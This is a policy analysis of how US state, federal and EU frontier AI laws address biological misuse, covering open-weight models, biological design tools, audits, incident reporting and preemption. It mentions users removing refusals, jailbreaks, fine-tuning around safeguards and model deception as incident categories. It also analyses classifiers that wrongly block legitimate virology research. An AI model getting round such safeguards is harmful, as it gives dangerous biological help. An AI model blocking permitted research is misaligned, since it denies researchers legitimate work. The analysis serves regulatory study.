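### Four developers

Four invented developers, with figures close to those of real ones, show how the tests work together:

- A leading laboratory trained its newest model with 3×10^26 operations, earns $20 billion a year and has spent $40 billion on AI in three years.
- A start-up trained a small but capable general-purpose model with 6×10^24 operations, earns $30 million a year and has spent $300 million.
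- A university group trained a biological design tool with 2×10^24 operations and put it online for anyone to download.
- A foreign company released an open-weight language model that took 6×10^24 operations. It earns $200 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion.

| Developer | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU systemic-risk rules | A capability test for biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
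| Leading laboratory | Inside, upper tier | Inside, very large tier | Inside | Inside if the model is dangerous |
| Start-up | Outside | Outside | Outside unless the Commission designates the model | Inside if the model is dangerous |
| University group | Outside | Outside | Almost certainly outside | Inside only if the test includes designing molecules |
| Foreign open-weight company | Outside | Outside | Outside unless the Commission designates the model | Inside if the model is dangerous, but hard to enforce |

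The American texts cover only the laboratory. The foreign company is big enough for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but the financial tests apply only to companies that have passed the compute threshold, and it has not. Its nationality does not affect coverage. Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use. If the company did train a model above the threshold, it would have only the lighter duties under the state laws, because it earns less than $500 million a year. Those laws also let an attorney general seek civil penalties only from large developers. A penalty against a larger foreign company might still be very difficult to collect if that company had no American assets.

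Revenue alone would not exclude the university, since many large universities take in more than $500 million a year. The compute threshold and the requirement that a foundation model be general exclude it. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York that are doing academic research on AI models. This exemption would not cover a university in Boston, even if New Yorkers used its model, and neither SB 53 nor SB 315 contains one like it.

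The three developers outside the law may pose more than a little biological risk. Epoch gives Kimi K2.5 about the same overall score as OpenAI's o3, which beat most virology experts at troubleshooting. Epoch's index mostly reflects general ability, so Kimi K2.5 may be weaker than o3 at virology. Still, a model from a company in the start-up's position could plausibly have the kind of knowledge that led the large companies to strengthen their safeguards in 2025, and no American frontier law would require that model to have safeguards.

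Even the leading laboratory, OpenAI, is only partly covered, because the compute threshold applies to each model separately. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, took 4.9×10^24 operations to train, about a twentieth of the American threshold. It estimates 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, which would put that model above the European threshold and below the American one, though this estimate is also speculative.

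A small model can also gain ability from a large one through distillation, or training on the larger model's answers, and this training may take little compute. New York's earlier bill dealt with distilled models explicitly, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version follows California's definition of a covered model, which does not mention them. A court could perhaps count the larger model's compute as part of the smaller one's, but the wording does not clearly support that.

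### Open-weight models after release

A statute can require the developer of an open-weight model to meet conditions before release, but once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer enforce a safeguard or withdraw the model.

The American laws apply to the release of a model's weights if the model is above the compute threshold. They define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying", which includes publishing its weights. The FRONTIER Act also names the release of weights as a change that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer could then test the model with its refusals removed, as an attacker would have it, while it could still decide not to publish.

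The law covers little after a model's release. The framework that large developers must write under SB 53 covers the security of "unreleased" weights, and the federal bill's equivalent covers "nonpublic" ones, so neither provision applies to published weights. People who alter a released model are probably not covered either. SB 53 counts someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold themselves, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Companies that only host or build on someone else's model are also not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

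A draft of Illinois's SB 315 addressed who is responsible for an altered model. Under the draft, if an unaffiliated person modified a model, the original developer did not count as the frontier developer of the modified version, but the modifier did if they met the definition. In May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) to delete that passage, and the bill the Senate passed does not contain it. Without the passage, one could argue either that the original developer stays responsible for foreseeable modifications or that nobody is responsible for them.

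### How long a rule on closed models protects

Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the lag were years instead of months, a law could concentrate on closed models and lose little.

Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) says that Epoch's figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. In cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that recent open models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for the same field. None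 of these estimates measures biology, where the lag could be shorter or longer.

If open models lag closed ones by about four months, and a closed model first becomes able to give seriously dangerous biological help in January, an open model could offer similar help by about May. Its users could switch off its refusals, and many of them would have few refusals to switch off. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model tested refused almost all of the dangerous biological questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio cites the four-month lag as a limit on what even the strongest safeguards on closed models can achieve.

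Legal timetables look slow by comparison. The FRONTIER Act would give newly qualified large developers 90 days to publish their safety frameworks, which is three-quarters of the lag. California reviews its definitions once a year, and the legislature must then approve any change.

The value of the delay depends on the kind of danger. If some fixed level of help makes a known pathogen accessible to novices, a rule on closed models postpones that danger by a few months but does not prevent it. If the main worry is that the newest models could help experts design something novel, the delay is more useful, because it repeats with each generation of models. Defenders with early access to the best closed models could use those months to prepare, for example by updating DNA screening. Large open models also need expensive hardware, so some attackers would have to rent a hosted copy, and the host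 might keep records.

The lag could also grow if companies stopped publishing their best models. Epoch's table lists Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, as open, but Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through a hosted service. An American law has limited influence over such decisions. The highest-scoring open model in the table, Kimi K2.6, is Chinese, so a ban on open releases by American developers would have left it available. Such a ban would also have gone against federal policy, since the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models.

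### Biological design tools

Lowering the compute threshold would bring in more language models, but on its own it would do little to cover biological design tools. Even with a threshold of 10^24 operations, low enough to include Evo 2, a statute would still cover only foundation models, which must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of uses. A model that processes and generates only DNA sequences can do many different things within biology, so it might barely meet the first and third conditions, but its developers would have a good argument that its output is not general. The AI Act has a similar problem because its strictest rules apply only to general-purpose models.

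Size is a particularly poor guide to how dangerous these tools are. Hopkins notes that biological models are smaller than frontier models but may have more worrying biological abilities because of the data they learn from. She adds that the performance of at least some of them depends on the choice of data and training strategy as well as on scale. Two models of equal size could therefore differ greatly in danger if one was trained on data about ordinary soil bacteria and the other on detailed data about how viruses spread between people.

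Hopkins proposes choosing which biological models to evaluate by considering several factors together, including training data, generality, compute, and how easily the models work with others. She wrote this for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models under voluntary agreements. In 2025, she thought very few biological models were on a par with frontier systems. The same factors could work in a statute, though it would need to define more precisely how they combine.

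Training data may be the most practical starting point. Developers know before training whether their data includes information on the transmissibility of human pathogens, so a data test gives early notice, as a compute test does. It would also exempt the many tools that design enzymes or predict the shapes of harmless proteins. But a model might learn something dangerous from data that seemed safe, so a data test would work better as a reason to examine a model than as proof that it is dangerous.

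Many of the makers are university groups with no compliance staff and a strong tradition of publishing their work in full. A duty to keep a tool on a controlled server might cost such a group more than building the tool did. Some tools are commercial, such as ESM3 Large, which Hopkins describes as a closed model. The non-profit NTI (2026) also reports that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites while keeping their weights and data private. This lets providers check customers and watch for misuse, but NTI cautions that limited access can also make it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do.

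### Controlling the most sensitive biological data

Some biosecurity specialists would rather control data than models. Compute is getting cheaper and open models are spreading, but nobody can train a model on data they do not have. These specialists would restrict a small amount of data that could help someone start a pandemic, mainly data on how pathogens spread and evade immunity, and leave other biological data open.

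Hopkins describes a proposal for Data Access Levels, which would set stricter access conditions for more sensitive data. Anyone could download data at the lowest level. Higher levels would require proof of identity, and the highest might require accreditation as a researcher. GISAID, the international system for sharing influenza data, already verifies users' identities before giving them access. Hopkins suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should identify the datasets of concern, and that scientists should have to follow the access rules to receive federal funding or use government computers. Congress included a section on biological data in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act.

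The proposal is strongest for data that do not exist yet. Automated laboratories may soon run thousands of experiments and produce large, orderly datasets ideal for training. Restricting these from the start is much easier than recalling a file that researchers have already copied. Hopkins makes the same point about a proposed programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal land. She thinks the programme should leave out potential pandemic pathogens or store their data securely.

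Access levels can do very little to control data that are already public. A funding condition would also miss private companies and foreign laboratories that take no federal money. Access levels would hinder public health work, because researchers track outbreaks and design vaccines with some of the same data. A three-week wait for accreditation could delay that work during an outbreak, so the highest levels would need a quick route for emergencies.

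### Narrow or broad

In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature wrote that the law should follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." But it also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

The arguments for a narrow law concern fairness to small developers and the limited attention of regulators. Five to eight companies can afford lawyers and safety teams, and a small state office can realistically read what they publish. If the same law covered several hundred start-ups and university groups, most of the paperwork would concern models with no dangerous biological ability, and some useful tools for making medicines might never appear.

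Supporters of a broader law can reply that someone who wants biological help has no reason to use a model the law covers if an open model of similar ability is free. A narrow law would then burden the companies with the strongest safeguards and exempt those with the weakest. This objection is serious only if the models the law exempts are good enough to help. The evidence on that is mixed, since the only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. But open models have now reached roughly that level of general ability, and they are still improving.

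A fixed compute threshold will also become worse at identifying the models that need regulation. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be far behind the frontier, so the law would cover more models that do not need it. It would also miss more models that do, because better algorithms will make models below the threshold more capable. The FRONTIER Act allows the threshold only to be raised, which would fix the unnecessary coverage but leave out even more models that need regulation.

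Legislators could reduce the conflict by keeping the expensive duties for the largest companies and letting a regulator designate individual models below the compute line, as the European Commission can, if their abilities or training data gave good reason for concern. A start-up or a university would have duties only if its model were designated. The regulator would have to designate an open-weight model before its release, so it would need some advance notice, perhaps from a short biological test that developers ran before publishing the weights of any capable model. California has the first chance to consider something like this, because the Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027.

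## What a statute can require developers to do

The state laws, the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act impose five kinds of duty on developers. A developer may have to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It may also have to report serious incidents, pay for an independent audit, reduce risk to a set standard, or obey an emergency order that suspends a model.

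Some statutory duties require a company to have safeguards against biological misuse. Others only require it to describe its safeguards accurately, so a company with poor safeguards can still comply.

| Duty | Example | Timing | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | SB 53 | In force; developer must publish changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation | California attorney general |
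| Report incidents | SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | California attorney general |
| Report incidents | RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York attorney general |
| Pay for an independent audit | FRONTIER Act | Within a year of enactment, then yearly | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general, or state attorneys general who opt in |
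| Reduce risk to a set standard | EU AI Act | Continuous | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| Obey an emergency order | FRONTIER Act | From the moment the developer receives it | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | US attorney general |

For a laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. The European maximum would be $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a year-long breach of the audit duty could cost $365 million, because each day counts as a separate violation.

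### Publishing a framework and following it

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests its models against them, and applies safeguards and other measures to reduce risk. The developer decides what to commit to in the framework, and the law then requires it to keep those commitments.

SB 53 makes a specific promise riskier than a vague one, which gives developers an awkward incentive to be vague. A company that promises to run a biological classifier on every model that passes a certain test breaks the law if it later switches the classifier off to save money. Another company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" may well be complying when it releases an equally capable model with no classifier. Publication offsets this incentive a little, because customers and journalists can compare the two companies'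 documents.

A developer that commits to a classifier in its framework could later change the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so it could drop the classifier before explaining why. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can admit that a safeguard is weak without breaking that rule.

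The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives imposes a similar duty, but its drafting has a gap. Its list of what a framework must cover refers twice to "such mitigation", but no item asks the developer to explain which mitigations it applies. The bill's definition of a framework does mention protocols to "mitigate" risk, so a court would probably infer that requirement. More importantly, the new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. A regulation could require every framework to address biological weapons specifically. Whether a regulation could require a classifier is less certain, because the bill's list concerns information about what the developer does.

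### Reporting incidents

A developer can comply with a reporting duty without any biological safeguard. It may even have less to report without one, because reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, and a developer that does not monitor its users will discover fewer incidents.

The definition of an incident leaves a larger gap. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control over a model, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53 covers the first two only if they result in death or injury.

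Suppose a user gets past a classifier and spends three weeks obtaining detailed help with a pathogen. The company then notices and closes the account before anyone is hurt. Neither text clearly requires the company to tell the government. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on actual harm, such as death or serious damage to health. A regulator could learn a great deal from such near misses, particularly if several companies had seen the same pattern, but it would have to rely on companies to report them voluntarily.

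The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to summarize catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models and send the summary to the Under Secretary every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. This requirement would cover a dangerous model before release, but not the outside user in the example.

### Independent audits

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would extend yearly audits to every large developer. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems. The developer would have 30 days to publish the report, with redactions where necessary.

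Under the bill, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, so a developer that promised almost nothing in its framework could pass every year.

Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier, an organisation licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate under the bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months. If it recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to explain its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was enough.

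The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, covers an earlier draft of the bill and mentions biosecurity and CBRN uplift in its passage on verifiers. It argues that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. The bill also lets verifiers subcontract part of their work to specialists, so a software auditing firm could bring in virologists.

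The bill is weakest when a developer ignores the verifier. It would fine a company for refusing access, missing a report or misrepresenting the facts, but its list of violations does not clearly include failing to correct a biological safeguard. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and these might close the gap. If they did not, the pressure on the developer would come mainly from publicity, unless the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would then have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order.

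The developer would also choose and pay its verifier. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but the bill removes another reason, the fear of being sued, by protecting them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

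Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at a panel on 1 December his state was considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies pick their own auditors, as Keith reports. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), replied that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure. His objection has some merit in biology, where researchers still disagree about how to measure uplift. It applies more to the verifiers, who would judge adequacy, than to compliance auditors, who only need to compare a company's conduct with its framework.

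### Reducing risk to a set standard

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a biological safeguard directly. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must "assess and mitigate" that risk, regardless of what they have promised. This includes the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The Act does not specify which safeguards developers must use. Examples in the code of practice include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse harmful requests, and releasing it in stages. Under the code, safeguards should withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning (further training that alters a model's behaviour) and should suit the way the company releases the model. An open-weight model would therefore need protection that its users could not simply remove.

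A company that signs the code still sets part of the standard itself, because it decides which risks are acceptable. However, the Commission can do its own evaluation of the model and require further mitigation if it finds serious grounds for concern. It can also restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it. California's attorney general can enforce a company's framework, but SB 53 does not give the state a similar power to decide that the framework's safeguards are too weak.

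The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so there has been little time to see how demanding it will be in practice.

### Suspending a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time for them.

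The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could go to court only after a final order, except on constitutional claims, and suing would not automatically suspend the order.

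An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access instead of shutting down the whole model, and it could depend on whether "specified safeguards" are in place. The Secretary could therefore block a model's release until the developer added a working biological classifier. This is the bill's most direct way to require a particular safeguard, but the Secretary could use it only in emergencies.

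It is unclear how serious an emergency would have to be. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, even if the attack could be years away. A court might well require more, since the section's title refers to emergency orders.

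The order would also cover the developer's modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would have much less effect on published weights, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. Someone who had downloaded the weights independently could probably keep using them.

This section of the bill would also limit the government. No federal official, including the president, could use any other authority to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Even so, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions mandatory kill switches among the ideas gaining bipartisan support.

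### Reasonable measures or a guaranteed result

A statute can set a process standard, which judges what the developer did, for example whether it took "reasonable" measures against a known risk. It can also set an outcome standard, such as "the model must not assist with a biological weapon", which judges what the model did. A single harmful answer would then break the law, however careful the developer had been.

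An outcome standard, which judges developers by whether their safeguards work, is easy to state, and companies cannot meet it with paperwork alone. It lets the developer, who understands the model better than a regulator does, choose the safeguards. It also still applies when users find new ways around them, since a company could not defend itself by pointing to a classifier that users had learned to bypass.

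Safeguards make mistakes, so a developer penalized by statute for every harmful answer would have to make its classifier extremely strict, remove most biology from the model, or stop offering the model. Courts would also struggle to decide whether a particular answer had "assisted" anyone, especially if the user never built anything.

A company can meet a process standard by holding the right meetings and writing the right documents, and still release a dangerous model. The risk of this depends largely on whether the law requires reasonable measures or, as SB 53 mostly does, only a description of the measures the company has chosen.

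New York considered a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have required "appropriate safeguards" and barred a developer from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final law has no such ban. Such a rule would have required a company to have a biological safeguard when its model needed one, without making every failure to block a harmful request a violation.

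The EU's duty to mitigate and the FRONTIER Act's adequacy test are also compromises between requiring a process and requiring an outcome. Both depend on how much risk remains after the developer has applied its safeguards, so one bad answer from a model would be evidence of a problem but would not by itself show that the developer had broken the law.

### What false alarms cost legitimate research

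A strict outcome standard would be very burdensome. Suppose a model receives 10 million biology queries, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The classifier would still miss 5 harmful queries, and it would flag about 50,000 harmless ones.

A classifier that stops 95 of 100 harmful queries may still block 0.5% of nearly 10 million legitimate ones, or about 50,000. Such a classifier is accurate by most ordinary measures, but only about one in 530 of its flags is correct because harmful queries are so rare.

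Suppose the developer then makes the classifier stricter because the law penalises each harmful answer. It now catches 99 of the 100 but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, or about 200,000 legitimate queries. Each of the four extra catches comes with roughly 37,500 more false alarms. The change could still be worthwhile if one of those four queries would have led to an epidemic, but it would be hard to justify if all four came from curious people with no laboratory.

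The share of flags that are correct also depends on how often people try to misuse the model. With 10,000 harmful queries instead of 100, about one in six of the original classifier's flags would be correct. A setting that seems far too cautious when misuse is rare might therefore be sensible during a coordinated attack, which is a reason for a statute not to fix an error rate.

False alarms would not affect all users equally. A student asking about photosynthesis would rarely trigger a classifier, but a virologist might do so every day. If a classifier wrongly blocked 0.5% of all queries, and virologists sent 1% of the queries but received half of the false alarms, it would wrongly block about a quarter of their queries. A regulator who looked only at the overall error rate would miss this problem.

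Human review could correct some of these mistakes. At five minutes per flag, reviewing all 50,000 would take about 4,200 hours, or about a year's work for two people. A large company could afford that, but a researcher in the middle of an experiment might need an answer the same day. The company could instead verify researchers' identities in advance and apply a looser filter to their accounts. That would help established laboratories more than independent scientists, students, and researchers in countries where the company has few ways to check credentials.

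Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish how many legitimate requests its safeguards block. Without that figure, a regulator can see the benefit of a stricter safeguard much more easily than the legitimate work it blocks. A statute could require developers to report these false alarms by field of research and offer a quick appeal. The reports should leave out the filter's exact settings, since attackers could use them.

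Under the FRONTIER Act's adequacy test, a verifier could reasonably conclude that a slightly weaker filter was better if the stricter one blocked vaccine research. But the test could also excuse too much, because a developer could weigh a popular model's large commercial benefits against a small chance of a very large epidemic.

### What the companies propose

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 includes duties to test models and publish the findings. OpenAI has also put forward a blueprint for federal law.

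Both companies would gain from some kinds of regulation. They already test their models and publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring this would add little to their costs, while a new competitor would have to hire staff to comply. A single federal law could also spare them from dealing with several state regulators.

The companies' proposals could still be good policy, and the companies know a lot about how these models fail. But legislators should check whether a proposal would ever make the company behind it do something it would rather avoid. Mandatory publication probably would not, while an agency that could reject a company's biological safeguards as inadequate, or delay a profitable release, would be much more likely to.

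### Too weak or too heavy

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, the Great American AI Act, did include whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Employees may be the first to know that a company has weakened a biological filter before a launch, a change that an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss.

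In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted clearer auditing provisions.

Other critics think even much lighter rules go too far. Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, resembled California's law, but the White House told the state senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

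Industry groups make a more detailed case about cost. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so it is little help in estimating the cost of requiring a handful of frontier companies to guard against biological weapons.

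Schruers's point about conflicting state definitions is weaker here than in other areas of AI law. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, so a company can use much of the same framework in all three. The remaining differences, such as Illinois's audit requirement and the reporting deadlines, are only a nuisance for companies of this size.

### Who has the final say, Congress or the states

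The June draft would have blocked a range of state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it, warning that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state measures in court. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

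The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, narrowed the preemption to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It also removed the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate the people and businesses that use AI. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, a group that had criticised the draft.

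The remaining preemption matters a great deal for biology because it covers most of what the three state frontier laws do. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause itself is less clear, because it stops states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new.

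The preemption clause would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have a year after that to publish their first federal frameworks. California's framework duty could therefore lapse months before the federal one began. A simple fix would be to keep state laws in place until their replacements are ready, as AVERI asked Congress to do.

The bill would also leave a permanent gap in incident reporting. It would bar states from requiring developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation", but its own definition of a critical safety incident does not include such failures. If a biological classifier stopped working for a week and nobody was hurt, the developer might have no duty to tell either the federal government or a state.

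Congressman Jay Obernolte's main argument for preemption is consistency. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, he and Trahan presented the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. There is a good case for federal rules on biological risk, because pathogens and AI services cross state borders. Even Fiefia would leave such risks to Congress. But a national minimum would also cover risks that cross state borders, and it would let states correct mistakes in the federal law without waiting for Congress to amend it.

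Trahan's outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If the wider reporting included failed safeguards, it would close the gap at the federal level.

Broadband Breakfast points out that a minimum standard requires somebody to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state required developers to report every serious failure of a biological safeguard within 15 days, while the federal law required reports only of actual harm, but within 72 hours. A court that compared the two laws as a whole could choose the state law for its broader coverage or the federal law for its shorter deadline. If it compared them one provision at a time, it could keep the state's broader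 definition and apply the federal deadline to incidents that both laws covered. Trahan could avoid years of litigation by specifying a provision-by-provision comparison in the full text.

Supporters of broad preemption also have fewer votes than they had in the summer. Even before the election, when Republicans still controlled Congress, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), but Obernolte's reluctance to accept the rewrite shows that their agreement may be fragile.

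Even without a new statute, the administration can still pressure states. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits that the Justice Department and xAI had brought against the original. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no such power.

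Neither Butler nor Fiefia expects Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within the next year. If they are right, frontier developers' main legal duties in the United States, including Illinois's audits, will come from state laws throughout 2027. Companies will have to publish and follow their frameworks, but no American statute will clearly require those frameworks to include an effective biological safeguard.

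## What US defence legislation does about AI and biological weapons

Of the texts before Congress, Section 1654 of the Senate committee's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) bill for fiscal 2027 probably comes closest to requiring biological safeguards that work, but it would apply only to AI that the armed forces buy or use. It would stop the Defense Department from acquiring certain models until they had undergone biosecurity testing and the Secretary of Defense had judged their safeguards appropriate. The four defence provisions already in force require much less. Two of them mention biology, and none governs the answers that commercial models give to members of the public.

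### Four provisions in force

| Provision | Subject | Who has the duty | Names biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, section 1069 | Biodefence reviews, which must consider attacks aided by AI | Federal officials who carry out the reviews | Yes |
| Fiscal 2026, section 245 | Biological data for AI, with tiered safeguards | Defense Department | Yes |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1513 | Security of AI that the Pentagon buys | Defense Department, and through it AI contractors | No |
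| Fiscal 2026, section 1533 | Assessment of AI models in military use | Defense Department | No |

Section 1069 requires officials to allow for attackers helped by AI when they review biodefence, the government's readiness for an outbreak or an attack. This could change what the government stockpiles or watches for, but it places no duty on the company whose model was used.

Section 245 is meant to make the data used to train biological models more useful for AI while giving more sensitive data stronger protection, much like the Data Access Levels that Hopkins describes. Those protections might affect a researcher who wanted to train a design tool on the department's data, but they would not affect someone asking a chatbot questions. The section was new in the final bill, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, so negotiators can add a provision on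 AI and biology at the last stage.

Section 1513 requires a cybersecurity framework for the Defense Department's AI, with requirements that take account of costs as well as benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The framework also covers physical security. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* calls the section an important first. The dangers it addresses include model theft and the poisoning of training data, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had pressed for the section.

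This kind of security has some value for biosecurity, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. But Section 1513 does little about users who get a model to answer forbidden questions through prompting, since they steal nothing and may be using ordinary paid accounts.

Section 1533 could cover biological uplift, because it requires assessments of what AI models do. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), a team under the department's chief digital and AI officer must assess major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030. The department could include biological tests in those assessments or leave them out. Lawfare, which publishes analysis of national security law, suggests that the assessments may focus less on safety than the statute's wording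 implies. It sees more agreement between Congress and the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

### The Senate committee's biosecurity rule

The fiscal 2027 proposal, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is much more specific. The armed services committee reported the bill on 15 June. Under section 1654, the department "may not procure, obtain, renew, or extend the use of" a covered model unless two conditions are met. The model must have "undergone biosecurity testing and evaluation" consistent with a framework that the Secretary of Defense develops. The Secretary must also determine that "appropriate mitigation measures and safeguards have been implemented commensurate with the risk."

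The second condition is unusual in American law on AI because an official would have to judge the safeguards themselves, which SB 53 does not clearly allow. If a model failed to meet the condition, its vendor would lose the sale.

The Secretary's framework would have to cover how far a model could "significantly lower barriers" to designing, acquiring, producing or spreading a biological agent. This test is similar to the EU code's, and closer to uplift than the "expert-level assistance" test in the state laws. Testers would also have to examine whether people could obtain harmful help through prompting, fine-tuning or connected tools. The evaluation would therefore cover circumvention, and a model that refused a plain request but helped a determined user ought to do badly. The framework would also have to include triggers for retesting the model after a material change, such as new tools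 or greater ability.

Section 1654 covers any model that the Secretary designates because its biological abilities, its scale, or the way people access or use it could present a material biosecurity risk. It has no compute threshold or revenue test, and it does not require a model to be general-purpose. Evo 2 and other biological design tools, which fall outside the state frontier laws, could therefore qualify.

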